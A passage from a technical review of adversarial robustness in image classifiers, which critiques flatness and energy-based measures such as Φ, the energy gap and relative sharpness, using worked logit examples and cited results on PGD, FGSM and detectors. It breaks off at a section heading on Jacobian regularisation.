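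If Φ for the undefended DDNet also shrank tenfold, it would be about −1,300. That is closer to zero than the −2,066.4 for the adversarially trained DDNet in the same paper, even though the undefended network would be no harder to fool than before. A difference in Φ between two networks could therefore be due entirely to the size of their logits. One could rule this out by rescaling the networks to a common logit size before measuring Φ, a step the paper does not include.

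Logit size can also distort measured robustness. Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD on a published CIFAR-10 defence after dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, the loss gradient was zero in almost every coordinate and the attack had little effect. Rescaling alone gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of robustness.

This problem makes networks with large logits look robust, while large logits make Φ more negative. It would therefore hide the correlation that Lin and colleagues found rather than create it. But if stronger defences also produced smaller logits, part of the movement of Φ towards zero would be due to logit size, not robustness.

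Scaling has the opposite effect on the flatness of the loss. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) multiplied the last-layer weights of trained networks by factors from 0.25 to 50, which changes the size of the logits without retraining. They followed the loss along the path of a weak PGD attack. With larger factors, the loss of most images hardly rose. At a factor of 50, it stayed almost constant until the attack reached a certain distance and then rose sharply.

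The two-coordinate example shows why. Multiplying its logits by ten gives (50, 10, 0), which makes the classifier almost certain of the first class. If that class is correct, the loss and its gradient are nearly zero, but the approximate mass score falls to −22.4. The loss looks flatter and the density steeper, even though the classifier makes the same decisions.

### What an invariant measure would need

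Attack designers have already dealt with this problem. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that its attack, FAB, finds the same adversarial example if all logits are multiplied by a positive constant or shifted by the same amount. Croce and Hein built the same two properties into the second loss of AutoAttack:

−(logit of the correct class − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

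For logits of (5, 1, 0) with the first class correct, this is −4/5, or −0.8. The value stays the same after dividing the logits by ten or adding 100 to each. For (2, 3, 0) it is +0.33, where the positive sign means the classifier is wrong. Φ does not have this invariance, and its sign does not show whether the classifier is wrong.

In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) found a similar weakness in the measure that Walter and colleagues used, which estimates how sharply the loss curves as the last-layer weights change. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class shifts all the logits equally, so the predictions stay the same, but it can make the measure arbitrarily large. On five trained CIFAR-10 ResNets, such a shift multiplied a term based on the measure by 100, while class probabilities changed by less than 10⁻¹³.

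Even a moderate shift can affect the measure. Setting the weights of one reference class to zero, a common convention, doubles the measure on average compared with weights that average to zero across the classes. Opazo corrects for this by subtracting the average weight vector from each class's weights before computing the measure.

Subtracting the average logit would correct Φ in the same way. This would remove the effect of shifts but not of scaling, and Φ would then measure only how quickly the classifier's confidence changes.

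### Slope and curvature

Φ measures slope, whereas much of the work on flat losses measures curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* uses the dominant eigenvalue, the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and reports smaller values for networks trained with its method.

Curvature at a single point gives limited information about the implied density. Many image classifiers consist of linear layers and ReLU units, which output either their input or zero. Such a network divides the space of images into regions within which every logit is a linear function of the image. The loss and the log density differ only by one logit and a constant, so within a region they have the same curvature, though their slopes can be very different.

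The logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions can only curve upwards, so if the density falls on both sides of a clean image, as it did in the plots of ordinary networks, the fall must come from creases between regions. Φ has an advantage here because sampling gradients at a grid of points can show the effect of these creases, while the curvature at the image can't.

Low curvature can also simply reflect the classifier's confidence. Walter and colleagues measured sharpness, their estimate of the curvature of the loss with respect to the last-layer weights, during ten-step PGD attacks at 8/255. Sharpness rose until the label changed, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising. The adversarial examples ended in regions that were flat because the network was confident of the wrong class.

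For small perturbations, slope usually matters more than curvature. Walter and colleagues derived a limit on how much the loss can rise near an image, using curvature and a smaller third-order term. Opazo showed that the derivation wrongly drops the slope at individual images. When training has converged, the slopes average to zero over the training set, but the slope at any one image need not be zero. In Opazo's counterexample, the loss rises by more than 210 times the supposed limit.

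Opazo also tested the five ResNets by perturbing their internal features in the direction that raised the loss fastest. When the perturbation was 0.1% of the feature vector's length, the slope typically contributed 10.6 times as much as the curvature term.

### Random points and a single attack

*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) uses separate measures for average and worst-case flatness, both designed not to change with scale. These measures concern how the loss on adversarial examples changes with the network's weights, but the distinction between average and worst case also applies to changes in the image. Φ is an average. A plot shows changes only along its two random directions, whereas the gradient length in Φ accounts for all 3,072 dimensions at each grid point. The random directions determine only where the gradient is measured.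 Φ can therefore detect a steep direction that a plot misses, but it doesn't follow an attack's path.

The energy gap, E(x) − E(x*), compares a clean image with one adversarial example. It measures the total change in log density between them, but it depends on the attack. In the two-coordinate example, with the first class correct, the gradient of the loss is about (−0.23, 0.03), so FGSM lowers the first coordinate and raises the second. With a budget of 8/255, this changes the log density by about −0.023. An attacker trying to lower the density itself would lower both coordinates, changing the log density by −0.088. The energy gap of an attack on the loss can therefore be small even where the density is steep.

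Another problem is that positive gaps for some images can cancel negative gaps for others in the average. The gap also depends on the size of the logits. Changing the logits from (5, 1, 0) to (2, 3, 0) gives a gap of −1.68, but dividing all the logits by ten shrinks it to −0.05.

The energy gap is useful for following a network during training, as Mirza and colleagues did in 2025. A network trained on one-step attacks sometimes abruptly loses its resistance to PGD. When this happened, the average gap on the training images rose sharply, away from zero. A network trained on PGD examples can lose robust accuracy on test images more gradually as training continues, and in that case the gap also moved away from zero, but downward.

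## Where adversarial examples fall under the classifier's own density

A flatness score doesn't show whether an attack moves an image to higher or lower implied density, and published claims about this appear to conflict. Lin and colleagues wrote that small perturbations make an image's log density drop and that adversarial examples "exploit this property". Zhu and colleagues seem to make the same claim when they call adversarial examples "high-energy samples near the real data", since high energy means low density. But Beadini and Masi (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, found that PGD examples have much lower energy than clean images, so the classifier's own density makes them more probable than the photographs they came from. In 2024, Mirza and colleagues confirmed this for PGD and found that some other attacks raise the energy instead.

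Part of the conflict arises because the papers use "energy" for different quantities. Zhu and colleagues meant the joint energy of an image and its true label, whereas Beadini and Masi measured the marginal energy of the image. An attack can raise the joint energy and lower the marginal energy, as in the earlier example where class 1 is correct and the logits go from (5, 1, 0) to (4, 9, 0).

### What raising the loss does to each energy

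Mirza and colleagues explain the low marginal energy with the identity that the cross-entropy loss equals E(x, y) − E(x). An untargeted attack tries to increase this difference, so its gradient has two parts:

∇L(x, y) = ∇E(x, y) − ∇E(x)

The first part pushes the joint energy of the true label up, and the second pushes the marginal energy down. In the example, the loss rises by 4.98, with 1.00 coming from the higher joint energy and 3.98 from the lower marginal energy. About four fifths of the increase therefore comes from the image becoming more probable under the implied density. The second part, −∇E(x), is also the gradient of the log of that density, so PGD partly follows the direction that JEM's sampler takes when it generates images.

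A targeted attack tries to reduce E(x, t) − E(x), where t is the wrong class the attacker has chosen. Both signs are now reversed, so the attack pushes the target's joint energy down and the marginal energy up. Suppose class 2 is the target and the logits go from (5, 1, 0) to (0, 4, 0). The target's joint energy falls from −1 to −4, and the marginal energy rises from −5.02 to −4.04. The image becomes about 0.37 times as probable as before.

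This argument shows a tendency but doesn't determine the outcome, because both parts of the gradient act on the same pixels. The logits (4, 9, 0) would give the targeted attack a lower loss than (0, 4, 0), 0.007 instead of 0.036, and the marginal energy would have fallen. With only two classes, the argument fails. Making one class less likely is the same as making the other more likely, so targeted and untargeted PGD take identical steps from the same starting point and can't have opposite effects on the density.

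### Measurements by type of attack

Mirza and colleagues tested the explanation in 2024 on a WideResNet-28-10, a common type of deep network, trained on CIFAR-10 without any defence. The network classified 94.78% of clean test images correctly. They used a budget of 8/255 for every attack except Carlini-Wagner (CW), which they limited by straight-line distance. Most attacks took 20 steps.

In 2025, Mirza and colleagues reported similar measurements for undefended networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They added FGSM and Diff-PGD to the comparison and left out FAB. The table combines the two studies.

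| Attack | What it does | Marginal energy compared with clean images |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | Takes many steps that raise the cross-entropy loss | Lower |
| APGD | Does the same but sets its own step size | Lower |
| PGD-KL | Takes many steps that change the class probabilities | Lower |
| Diff-PGD | Combines PGD with a diffusion model | Lower |
| FGSM | Takes one step that raises the cross-entropy loss | Higher |
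| APGD-T | Takes many steps towards a chosen wrong class | Higher |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label | Higher |
| APGD-DLR | Raises a ratio of logit differences | About the same or slightly higher |
| CW | Tries to put a wrong logit just above the correct one | About the same or slightly higher |
| Targeted CW | Does the same for a chosen wrong class | About the same |
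| Square Attack | Searches at random without gradients | About the same |

The results for PGD, APGD and APGD-T match the explanation, but APGD-T does not test it directly because its standard form uses a targeted version of the ratio loss rather than cross-entropy. Targeted CW barely changes the marginal energy, so targeting a class is not enough to raise it. Mirza and colleagues point out that CW's loss has no separate term that pushes the marginal energy down.

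FGSM is the clearest exception. It is untargeted and uses the cross-entropy loss, yet it raises the marginal energy. Mirza and colleagues suggest this might be because a single step is a coarse way to maximise the loss.

Their 2025 paper also describes the lower marginal energy after PGD as "decreased overall confidence". This is misleading, because lower marginal energy means larger logits, which usually go with higher confidence. The classifier is less confident in the correct class but may be very confident in a wrong one.

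### Before and after the label changes

A simple calculation gives a more specific reason for the FGSM result. Suppose an attack could adjust the logits directly instead of going through the pixels. A small step that raises the cross-entropy loss would then change the log implied density in proportion to

Σ_k p(k|x)² − p(y|x)

A training step, which lowers the loss, has the opposite effect. As long as the correct class has the highest probability, the expression can't be positive. For the logits (5, 1, 0) it is −0.02, because the adversarial step mainly lowers the largest logit. At (4, 9, 0), where the classifier is already confidently wrong, it is +0.98, because the step raises the largest logit.

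An untargeted attack should therefore lower the density at first, then raise it once a wrong class has the highest logit. FGSM uses only the gradient at the clean image, so it never reaches this second stage. PGD recomputes the gradient after each step and keeps increasing the classifier's confidence in the wrong class. The calculation is only a guide, because changing a pixel in a real network affects all the logits together.

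The effect of extra steps supports this reading. Beadini and Masi ran PGD for up to 40 steps, and the average marginal energy kept falling as they added steps. In one of their experiments, accuracy fell from 84% to 8% and then to 0% well before the last step, but the remaining steps still made the images more probable under the classifier. Mirza and colleagues also found that marginal energy fell in the WideResNet as they added steps, up to 50, while the joint energy of the true label rose.

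Continuing after the label changes is less useful for attacks that look for a small perturbation. The label changes where the two largest logits are equal. If the logits go from (5, 1, 0) to (3, 3, 0), the image reaches that boundary with about a quarter of its original density. If the wrong class's logit rises further before the two meet, the density may hardly change. This fits the results for FAB and CW.

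PGD-KL shows that an attack can lower the marginal energy without causing a mistake. It tries to maximise the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the class probabilities of the clean image and those of the attacked one. Mirza and colleagues show that this equals

Σ_k p(k|x) [E(x*, k) − E(x, k)] + E(x) − E(x*)

The attack can increase this divergence by making the classifier more confident in the correct class. If the logits go from (5, 1, 0) to (15, 1, 0), the KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.22 and the image becomes about 21,000 times as probable, while the classifier still predicts the correct class. Logits of (4, 9, 0) would make the classifier wrong and give a larger divergence of 4.8, but an attack that follows gradients can move towards either result.

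On the WideResNet, accuracy under PGD-KL levelled off at about 35%, although the marginal energy fell much as it did under PGD. The joint energies formed two groups, one where the attack had succeeded and the correct class's logit was lower, and another where that logit had risen and the attack had helped the classifier.

Marginal energy thus seems to follow the classifier's confidence, whether or not its answer is correct. We would expect this if the average logit changes little from image to image. In that case, calling one image more probable than another would mean little more than that the classifier is more confident about it.

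The size of the shift also depends on the network. On CIFAR-10, PGD lowered the marginal energy much less in deeper residual networks than in shallower ones. On CIFAR-100, the difference between networks of 20, 32 and 56 layers was smaller, and all three ended near −50. Mirza and colleagues link this to the larger number of classes. But with 100 classes, the marginal energy can be at most log 100 (about 4.6) lower than the negative of the largest logit, so most of a value near −50 must come from large logits. Networks with larger logits also show larger energy shifts even if they make the same decisions, so logit scale could explain part of the effect of depth.

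### Detecting attacks by their energy

Beadini and Masi used the low energy of PGD examples to build a detector, which flags any image whose marginal energy is below a threshold. It needs no training apart from the choice of threshold. On CIFAR-10, it caught 98.38% of PGD examples at a budget of 8/255 and wrongly flagged 1.62% of clean images. It caught 85.45% of APGD examples.

On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the detector caught 98.24% of PGD examples at 8/255 and 99.6% of the stronger ones at 16/255. For comparison, Beadini and Masi cite another study's detection rate of 94.39% on CIFAR-10 for a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, though the conditions may have differed.

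Energy-based detectors flag images as unfamiliar when their energy is too high, so they would treat most PGD examples as more familiar than real photographs. Researchers still use energy to detect unfamiliar images. *TriScore* (2026), for example, combines it with two other signals. The paper notes that a trained classifier can give some classes systematically larger logits even when the evidence for them is no stronger, so *TriScore* subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy.

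The same bias could affect comparisons of clean and adversarial images. If the logits for "truck" are generally 3 higher than those for "cat", an attack that changes the prediction from cat to truck could lower the marginal energy by about 3 without creating stronger evidence for the new class. Over a whole test set, such differences would partly cancel unless the attack tended to move predictions towards classes with large logits.

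The detector also fails against an attacker who takes it into account. Beadini and Masi produced adversarial examples whose energies largely overlapped those of clean images, which made the detector useless. These examples still reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%, though the attack took slightly more steps. Uesato and colleagues had found the same weakness in a detector based on a PixelCNN. Low marginal energy is therefore a side effect of how PGD usually searches, and an attack can fool the classifier without it.

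### How far the accounts can be reconciled

Zhu and colleagues' claim holds for the joint energy, but it adds little to the fact that the attack worked. The joint energy is the negative of the correct class's logit, and lowering that logit is the most direct way to cause a mistake. Zhu and colleagues also tested an attack that only raises the joint energy and has no term for the marginal energy.

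| Attack on a WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.39% | 78.54% |
| Ordinary attack on the loss | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Attack on the joint energy alone | 0.11% | 0.10% |

The two attacks were almost equally effective. This is further evidence that an attacker gains little from deliberately making an image more probable.

The claim by Lin and colleagues is harder to defend. Their histograms show only that random perturbations lower the density of an ordinary network, so PGD could still raise it along a few chosen directions. But if PGD examples end up at higher density, the drop that random perturbations cause can't explain why they fool the network. It may still be true that attacks exploit how quickly the logits change around an image, whatever the effect on density, but this is a weaker claim. Of the gradient attacks on the cross-entropy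 loss in the table, only FGSM gives a result that fits the original claim.

For networks that resist attack, the conflict is smaller, because their energies change less. Jiang and colleagues measured the average energy difference between clean images and their adversarial versions on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Average energy difference | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.18 | 0.06% |
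| JEM | 5.93 | 7.28% |
| SADA-JEM | 2.66 | 43.64% |
| Trained on PGD examples | 1.46 | 55.08% |
| Trained with TRADES, which uses the KL attack | 1.01 | 56.10% |
| Jiang and colleagues' hybrid | 0.89 | 66.12% |

Robust accuracy is higher each time the energy difference is smaller. But if the table reports joint energies, as the accompanying plots do, dividing the ordinary network's logits by ten would cut its difference to 1.02, almost the same as for TRADES, without making it more robust. The ranking may still reflect something real about robustness, but we can't separate that from the size of the logits with these numbers alone.

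The classifier's density differs most sharply from that of a separate density model. Ordinary PGD examples on CIFAR-10 are far less probable than clean images under a PixelCNN but more probable than clean images under an undefended classifier, so at least one of the two densities must be wrong about natural images. Mirza and colleagues accept that the attacked images lie outside the true distribution and call them "more likely" only under the model's density. An ordinary classifier's implied density therefore doesn't give PGD examples the low probability that Lin and colleagues' account requires.

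Jiang and colleagues still use the older description, placing adversarial examples in "low-density, thus high-energy regions" and saying that adversarial training pulls them back to high density. This is a claim about the density of images, but their plots show the joint energy of images and labels, which can rise even when the density of the image also rises.

JEM would be a better test than an ordinary classifier because it is trained to fit its marginal density to real images. Jiang and colleagues' plots show that attacks raise JEM's joint energy, but they don't show whether the attacked images become less probable under the marginal density.

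## Whether a flat landscape implies a robust classifier

Lin and colleagues don't set out their case for flatness as a formal argument, but it has three steps:

1. Attacks need a steep change in implied density. In an ordinary network the density drops sharply a short way from a test image, and adversarial examples exploit the drop.
2. A flat landscape has no such change within the perturbation budget.
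3. A classifier with a flat landscape therefore resists attack.

The second step is true by definition, and the conclusion follows from the first two steps. If a classifier can be perfectly flat and still easy to attack, the first step must be false. Lin and colleagues stated that step cautiously, writing that deviations in the landscape are "connected to" what causes adversarial examples. They concluded that flatness matters most in the directions that attacks use. A landscape that is flat in every direction is also flat in those, so it tests this narrower claim too.

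### A perfectly flat landscape with every adversarial example intact

Take any classifier and subtract from each logit the log of the summed exponentials:

f̃_k(x) = f_k(x) − log Σ_j exp(f_j(x)) = log p(k|x)

This is a logit shift, so every class probability and every decision stays the same. The new logits are the logs of the class probabilities, so their exponentials sum to 1 for every image. The marginal energy is therefore zero everywhere, and the implied density is the same for a photograph, its adversarial version and television static.

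For example, the logits (5, 1, 0) become (−0.02, −4.02, −5.02). If an attack changes the original logits to (2, 3, 0), the transformed logits become (−1.35, −0.35, −3.35). The attack still changes the prediction to class 2, but the energy gap is 0 instead of −1.68.

The approximate mass score is also zero everywhere, because the probability-weighted average of the gradients of log p(k|x) is the gradient of Σ_k p(k|x), and that sum is always 1. The undefended DDNet's flatness score Φ would rise from −13,035.5 to 0, the best possible value, but its accuracy under Lin and colleagues' five-step attack would stay at 1.7%.

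Programmers often build this subtraction into a network as a final layer called log-softmax, while others leave it to the loss function. Moving it from the loss function into the network can change Φ from −13,000 to 0 without changing the classifier.

The opposite construction starts with a robust classifier and adds the same steep function to every logit, such as 1,000 times the red value of the first pixel. The classifier would be exactly as robust as before, but the gradient of the log density would have a length of about 1,000 at every point. On an 11 × 11 grid, Φ would be about −121,000, which is about nine times as steep as the undefended DDNet's landscape.

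Flatness of the implied density is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. A supporter could reply that the account is only about logits as training leaves them. Flatness might well predict robustness among such networks, but the density can't be what protects them, since changing it alone makes no difference to an attacker. Requiring the logits to average zero for every image would also rule out these constructions, because it fixes the shift.

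### Flattest where the classifier is easiest to fool

A classifier with only two logits, z and −z, meets that requirement. Let z = w · x, a weighted sum of the pixel values. The classifier chooses the first class if z is positive and the second if z is negative, so the decision boundary is where z = 0. The log implied density, up to a constant, and its gradient are

log(exp(z) + exp(−z)) = log(2 cosh z)

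∇ log p(x) = tanh(z) · w

The gradient vanishes exactly at the boundary, where the smallest perturbation changes the label. Far from the boundary, tanh(z) approaches 1 or −1 and the slope reaches its full size. If w has length 1, the straight-line distance to the boundary is just the absolute value of z:

| z | Distance to the boundary | Probability of the winning class | Slope of the log density |
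|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.998 | 0.995 |

In this classifier, an image is easier to attack when the density around it is flatter. An attack can also end at the same density it started from. Moving an image from z = 3 to z = −3 makes the classifier confidently wrong, and the density falls to a tenth of its original value at the boundary, then returns to that value.

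The example also suggests why flatness might go with robustness in practice. Rearranging the formulas gives

distance to the boundary = |z| · tanh|z| / (slope of the log density)

At least with two classes and linear logits, if two classifiers are equally confident about an image, the one with the flatter density has the more distant decision boundary. Flatness is therefore informative when confidence is held fixed, but Φ doesn't control for confidence. With more than two classes, the relationship can fail even at equal confidence.

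### The lead and how fast it shrinks

To change a label, an attacker has to close the gap between the correct logit and some other logit. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) distinguishes this gap, the logit margin, from the distance between the image and the decision boundary. The gap is a difference between outputs, whereas the distance is measured in the space of images. For a small step, the rate at which the gap can shrink connects the two:

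distance to class k ≈ (f_y(x) − f_k(x)) / ‖∇f_y(x) − ∇f_k(x)‖_q

Here y is the correct class, and the smallest value over all other classes k estimates how far the image is from being misclassified. The norm in the denominator is the sum of absolute values (q = 1) when the budget limits the change to each coordinate, and the ordinary length (q = 2) when it limits straight-line distance. The estimate is exact for linear boundaries if we ignore the limits on valid pixel values.

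Adding the same value to every logit leaves both differences unchanged, and multiplying every logit by a positive constant leaves the ratio unchanged. The estimate therefore has both of the invariances that Φ lacks.

The two measures use the same gradients differently, as the earlier two-coordinate image shows. Its logits are (5, 1, 0), with gradients (2, 1), (−10, 4) and (0, −3), and the first class is correct. The logit gap between classes 1 and 2 is 4, and the difference between their gradients is (12, −3), whose absolute values sum to 15. The estimated distance to class 2 is therefore 4/15, or about 0.27 per coordinate. The estimated distance to class 3 is 5/6, so class 2 is closer.

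The logit that makes class 2 dangerous contributes almost nothing to the density's gradient. In the direction that closes the gap fastest, the gap shrinks at a rate of 15, while the log density initially falls at a rate of only 0.74. If the logits are linear, the image reaches the boundary with logits of about (4.73, 4.73, −0.80) and is about 1.5 times as probable as at the start. An attacker can therefore close the gap quickly and reach a wrong label while the density hardly changes.

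### When a gradient at one point is not enough

The distance estimate uses gradients at the clean image and can fail if the logits change nonlinearly around it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this failure in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*. They took 42 pretrained networks that turn images into features, trained a linear classifier on each for 100 ImageNet classes, and attacked the resulting classifiers with a Euclidean (L2) budget of 0.25.

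For each correctly classified image, they divided the gap to the closest competing class by the largest drop that the gradient predicts within the budget. This ratio, λ, is the estimated distance divided by the budget. If the logits were linear, an image would survive whenever λ was above 1. Two further terms correct for bending:

m = λ + κ − 1 − ρ

The term κ is the part of the predicted drop that one step does not produce, and ρ, called drift, is the extra drop that an iterative attack produces. Both are fractions of the predicted drop, and the image survives if m is positive. With λ = 1.5, κ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.9, m is −0.2. The gradient at the clean image suggested that the image could withstand a budget 50% larger, but the iterative attack succeeded.

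A ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correct answers under ten steps of PGD but only 8.4% under 200, while DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2.0 percentage points between ten and 200 steps. Across the 42 networks, this loss had almost no rank correlation with the survival rate under ten steps (−0.006), but its correlation with the median drift under ten steps was 0.811. Without dividing the extra drop by the gradient's prediction, that correlation was only 0.580.

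The gradient's prediction could be accurate by accident. In one network, Huang and colleagues selected images for which the ten-step attack had lowered the gap by about as much as the gradient predicted. Of these images, 91.7% survived 200 steps when κ and ρ were both small, but only 33.3% did when both were large and happened to cancel.

A guarantee needs a limit on the slope throughout the region an attacker can reach. A Lipschitz constant L provides one, because it limits how far the logits can move, measured as a straight-line distance, per unit of movement in the image. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes a result by Tsuzuku and colleagues from 2018, which implies that no perturbation shorter than

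gap / (√2 · L)

can change the label. The √2 arises because one logit can fall while another rises. With a gap of 4 and L = 10, the guaranteed distance is 0.28.

Such a guarantee is called a certificate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts it with a failed attack, which may only mean that the search missed an adversarial example. A certificate, however, can fail to cover a classifier that is in fact robust. According to Walter and colleagues, Lipschitz constants for a whole network tend to be too coarse to be useful, and accurate local ones are intractable to compute.

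### Flatness with respect to the weights

Much of the research on flatness and robustness concerns a different landscape, in which the image stays fixed and the network's weights change. A network is at a flat minimum if small changes to its weights barely raise the loss. Researchers usually want flat minima for the sake of generalisation. The best weights for new images differ a little from the best weights for the training images, and at a flat minimum this difference has little effect on the loss.

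Stutz and colleagues applied this reasoning to robust overfitting, in which adversarial training keeps improving robustness on training images while worsening it on test images. Their baseline network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, finished with 89.3% robust accuracy on training images and 37.2% on test images.

Both measures of flatness involve changing the weights and then computing new adversarial examples against the altered network. The average-case measure is the mean rise in loss over ten random changes, each up to half the size of the weights in every layer. The worst-case measure uses the most harmful change found within a much smaller range. Across the networks tested, the loss on adversarial test examples had a correlation of 0.85 with the average-case measure and 0.54 with the worst-case measure.

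Methods designed to find flatter minima also improved robustness, which is better evidence of a causal link than the correlation alone. But stopping the baseline's training early was at least as effective:

| Addition to adversarial training | Average rise in loss (lower is flatter) | Robust accuracy after full training | Robust accuracy with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.21 | 37.2% | 45.4% |
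| Entropy-SGD, which seeks flat minima | 0.28 | 41.4% | 43.1% |
| Weight clipping, which limits weight size | 0.41 | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 51.1% | 51.1% |

Each accuracy comes from 1,000 test images, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. Still, Entropy-SGD produced the flattest network in the table but did not beat the baseline trained with early stopping. Flatness seems to have helped mainly by limiting overfitting.

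These results offer little support for the density account. All the networks had adversarial training, and the measure requires attacking them. Stutz and colleagues warn against expecting flatness of the loss on clean images to track robustness. They also found that the largest curvature of the loss on adversarial examples was unrelated to robustness. Rescaling the baseline's weights changed this curvature from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936 without affecting robustness.

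### Flat regions on the wrong side of the boundary

Walter and colleagues tried to connect the loss landscape over the weights to the one over images. A classifier's last layer multiplies the image's features φ(x) by a matrix of weights w, so a change in the features has the same effect on the logits as some change in w. If the loss is flat with respect to w, it should also be stable when the image changes a little, provided the features don't change too quickly.

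Their measure, relative sharpness, has a simple formula for the cross-entropy loss:

κ_Tr = ‖w‖² · Σ_j p(j|x)(1 − p(j|x)) · ‖φ(x)‖²

The middle factor depends only on the class probabilities, not on which class is correct, and it is small when the classifier is confident. It is 0.048 for the logits (5, 1, 0) and rises to 0.52 at the boundary, with logits (3, 3, 0). At (4, 9, 0), where the classifier is confidently wrong, it falls to 0.014, so the landscape is flatter there than at (5, 1, 0), where the classifier is right.

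This explains why sharpness rose and then fell in the PGD experiments. The flat region beyond the boundary, called the "Uncanny Valley", appeared in four types of network on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. An adversarial example in this region is not fragile, because nearby images get the same wrong label.

Adversarial training moves the valley further away. In *The Uncanny Valley*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) trained networks with PGD budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and then attacked them with 20 steps at 12/255. Sharpness began to fall later in the attack as the training budget increased, and for networks trained above 5/255 the attack ended while the images were still in sharp regions. A stronger attack, with 50 steps at 24/255, could find valleys in adversarially trained networks too.

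In the later paper, the loss stayed low about 20 times as far from images in an adversarially trained ResNet as in an ordinary one. But the curvature was similar in both networks, and slightly higher in the robust one (1.0 against 0.6). Walter and colleagues attribute this to the robust network's lower confidence.

They also showed that flatness can make a classifier look robust when it isn't. Multiplying an ordinary ResNet's last-layer weights by 100 made its loss extremely flat and raised its accuracy under ten-step PGD from 0% to 93%. But the rescaled network still misclassified every adversarial example found before the change. PGD failed because the rescaling had removed the gradients it uses, as happens with the defences that AutoAttack was designed to expose.

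This kind of flatness differs from flatness of the implied density. Where a classifier is confidently wrong, the density's gradient is close to the gradient of the wrong logit, which can be large. Still, relative sharpness and Φ both conflate how the network responds to small changes with how confident it is.

### The bound that left out the slope

Walter and colleagues summarise their findings by saying that flatness implies "local but not global" robustness. The local part rests on a bound. If an image moves by at most δ in straight-line distance, they claim that its loss rises by at most

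δ²L²κ_Tr / (2r²) + δ³kmL⁶ / (24r³)

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the features, r is the smallest length of any feature vector, and k and m are the numbers of classes and features. The bound has no term for slope, on the assumption that training has reached a minimum. Rearranging the bound gives a certificate, a distance within which the loss can't rise by more than a chosen amount.

Opazo's counterexample uses three copies of the same input, x = 1, two labelled class 1 and one labelled class 0. The total loss is lowest when the classifier gives class 1 a probability of 2/3, which it does with weights of 0 and log 2. At this minimum the slopes of the three losses sum to zero, but none is zero. Raising the logit of class 1 would lower the loss on two examples and raise it on the third.

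Moving one of the class 1 examples from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232. The published bound allows a rise of only 0.000011, less than 1/210 of that. The bound omits the slope term, which alone predicts a rise of 0.00231 and so accounts for almost the whole error. The certificate also fails, because it gives a safe distance of 0.030 for a permitted rise of 0.0001, but a move of 0.01 raises the loss by more than 23 times that amount.

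Opazo's replacement keeps the slope. If h is the feature vector and d is a change to it, the loss rises by at most

‖g‖ · ‖d‖ + (D² / 8) · ‖d‖²

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes neither g nor D, so a shift of this kind can't affect the bound. In the counterexample it allows a rise of 0.002317, just above the true 0.002316. Solving it for a permitted rise ε gives a safe distance of

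2ε / (‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + D²ε/2))

This comes to about 0.0004 in the counterexample, around 1/70 of the published figure.

The repaired bound held in every test on five CIFAR-10 ResNets, with 2,048 images each. For changes of 0.001% of the feature vector's length, it was typically 4% above the actual rise in loss. At 1%, it was 38 times the actual rise, so it is of little use for larger perturbations. The bound applies to changes in features, and a guarantee for images requires dividing the safe distance by a Lipschitz constant for the rest of the network.

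Opazo's result invalidates the proof that low curvature alone guarantees a safe distance around each image. The repaired bound still gives some protection to an image that the classifier labels correctly and with high confidence, because the slope g is also small there. The counterexample disproves a guarantee about the loss, but it contains no adversarial example in the usual sense, because the input keeps its label when it moves to 0.99.

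Neither the Uncanny Valley measurements nor the rescaling experiment depends on the bound, so the counterexample doesn't affect them. Opazo's separate objection, that shifting the weights can inflate relative sharpness, doesn't affect the shape of the curves, because such a shift changes ‖w‖² by the same factor at every step of an attack. Sharpness would still rise to a peak and then fall.

### What a flatness measure would need

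The three-step argument would need a measure of flatness that is invariant to shifting and scaling, which Φ is not. The measure would also have to compare the slope with the correct class's lead, because a slope too small to erase a large lead can still erase a small one. It would have to use the slope of the gap between the correct class and each competing class, in the direction that closes the gap fastest, at every point within the budget.

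One quantity that satisfies all of this is the steepest slope, anywhere within the budget, of the gap between the correct class and a competitor, divided by the gap at the clean image. The slope is measured in the norm that matches the budget. If this ratio times ε is below 1 for every competitor, no perturbation within the budget can change a correct label. Computing the slope exactly is as hard as computing a local Lipschitz constant, so in practice a guarantee would require an upper bound on it.

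Walter and colleagues draw a related conclusion from their results and call for measures that separate the network's features from the confidence of its last layer. Dividing the slope by the lead partly separates the two, because rescaling the last layer doesn't change the ratio.

This quantity does not include the implied density. To argue from a flat density to a robust classifier, one would have to show that training ties the slope of the density to the slopes of the gaps closely enough that flattening the density also flattens the gaps.

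## Penalties that flatten the landscape in every direction

Researchers can train a classifier to have a flatter implied density and directly test whether this makes it robust. Lin and colleagues trained classifiers with a penalty called AMSReg, which is meant to flatten the implied density around each image. They adapted it from Jacobian regularisation, an older penalty that limits how fast the logits change as the image changes.

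### Jacobian regularisation

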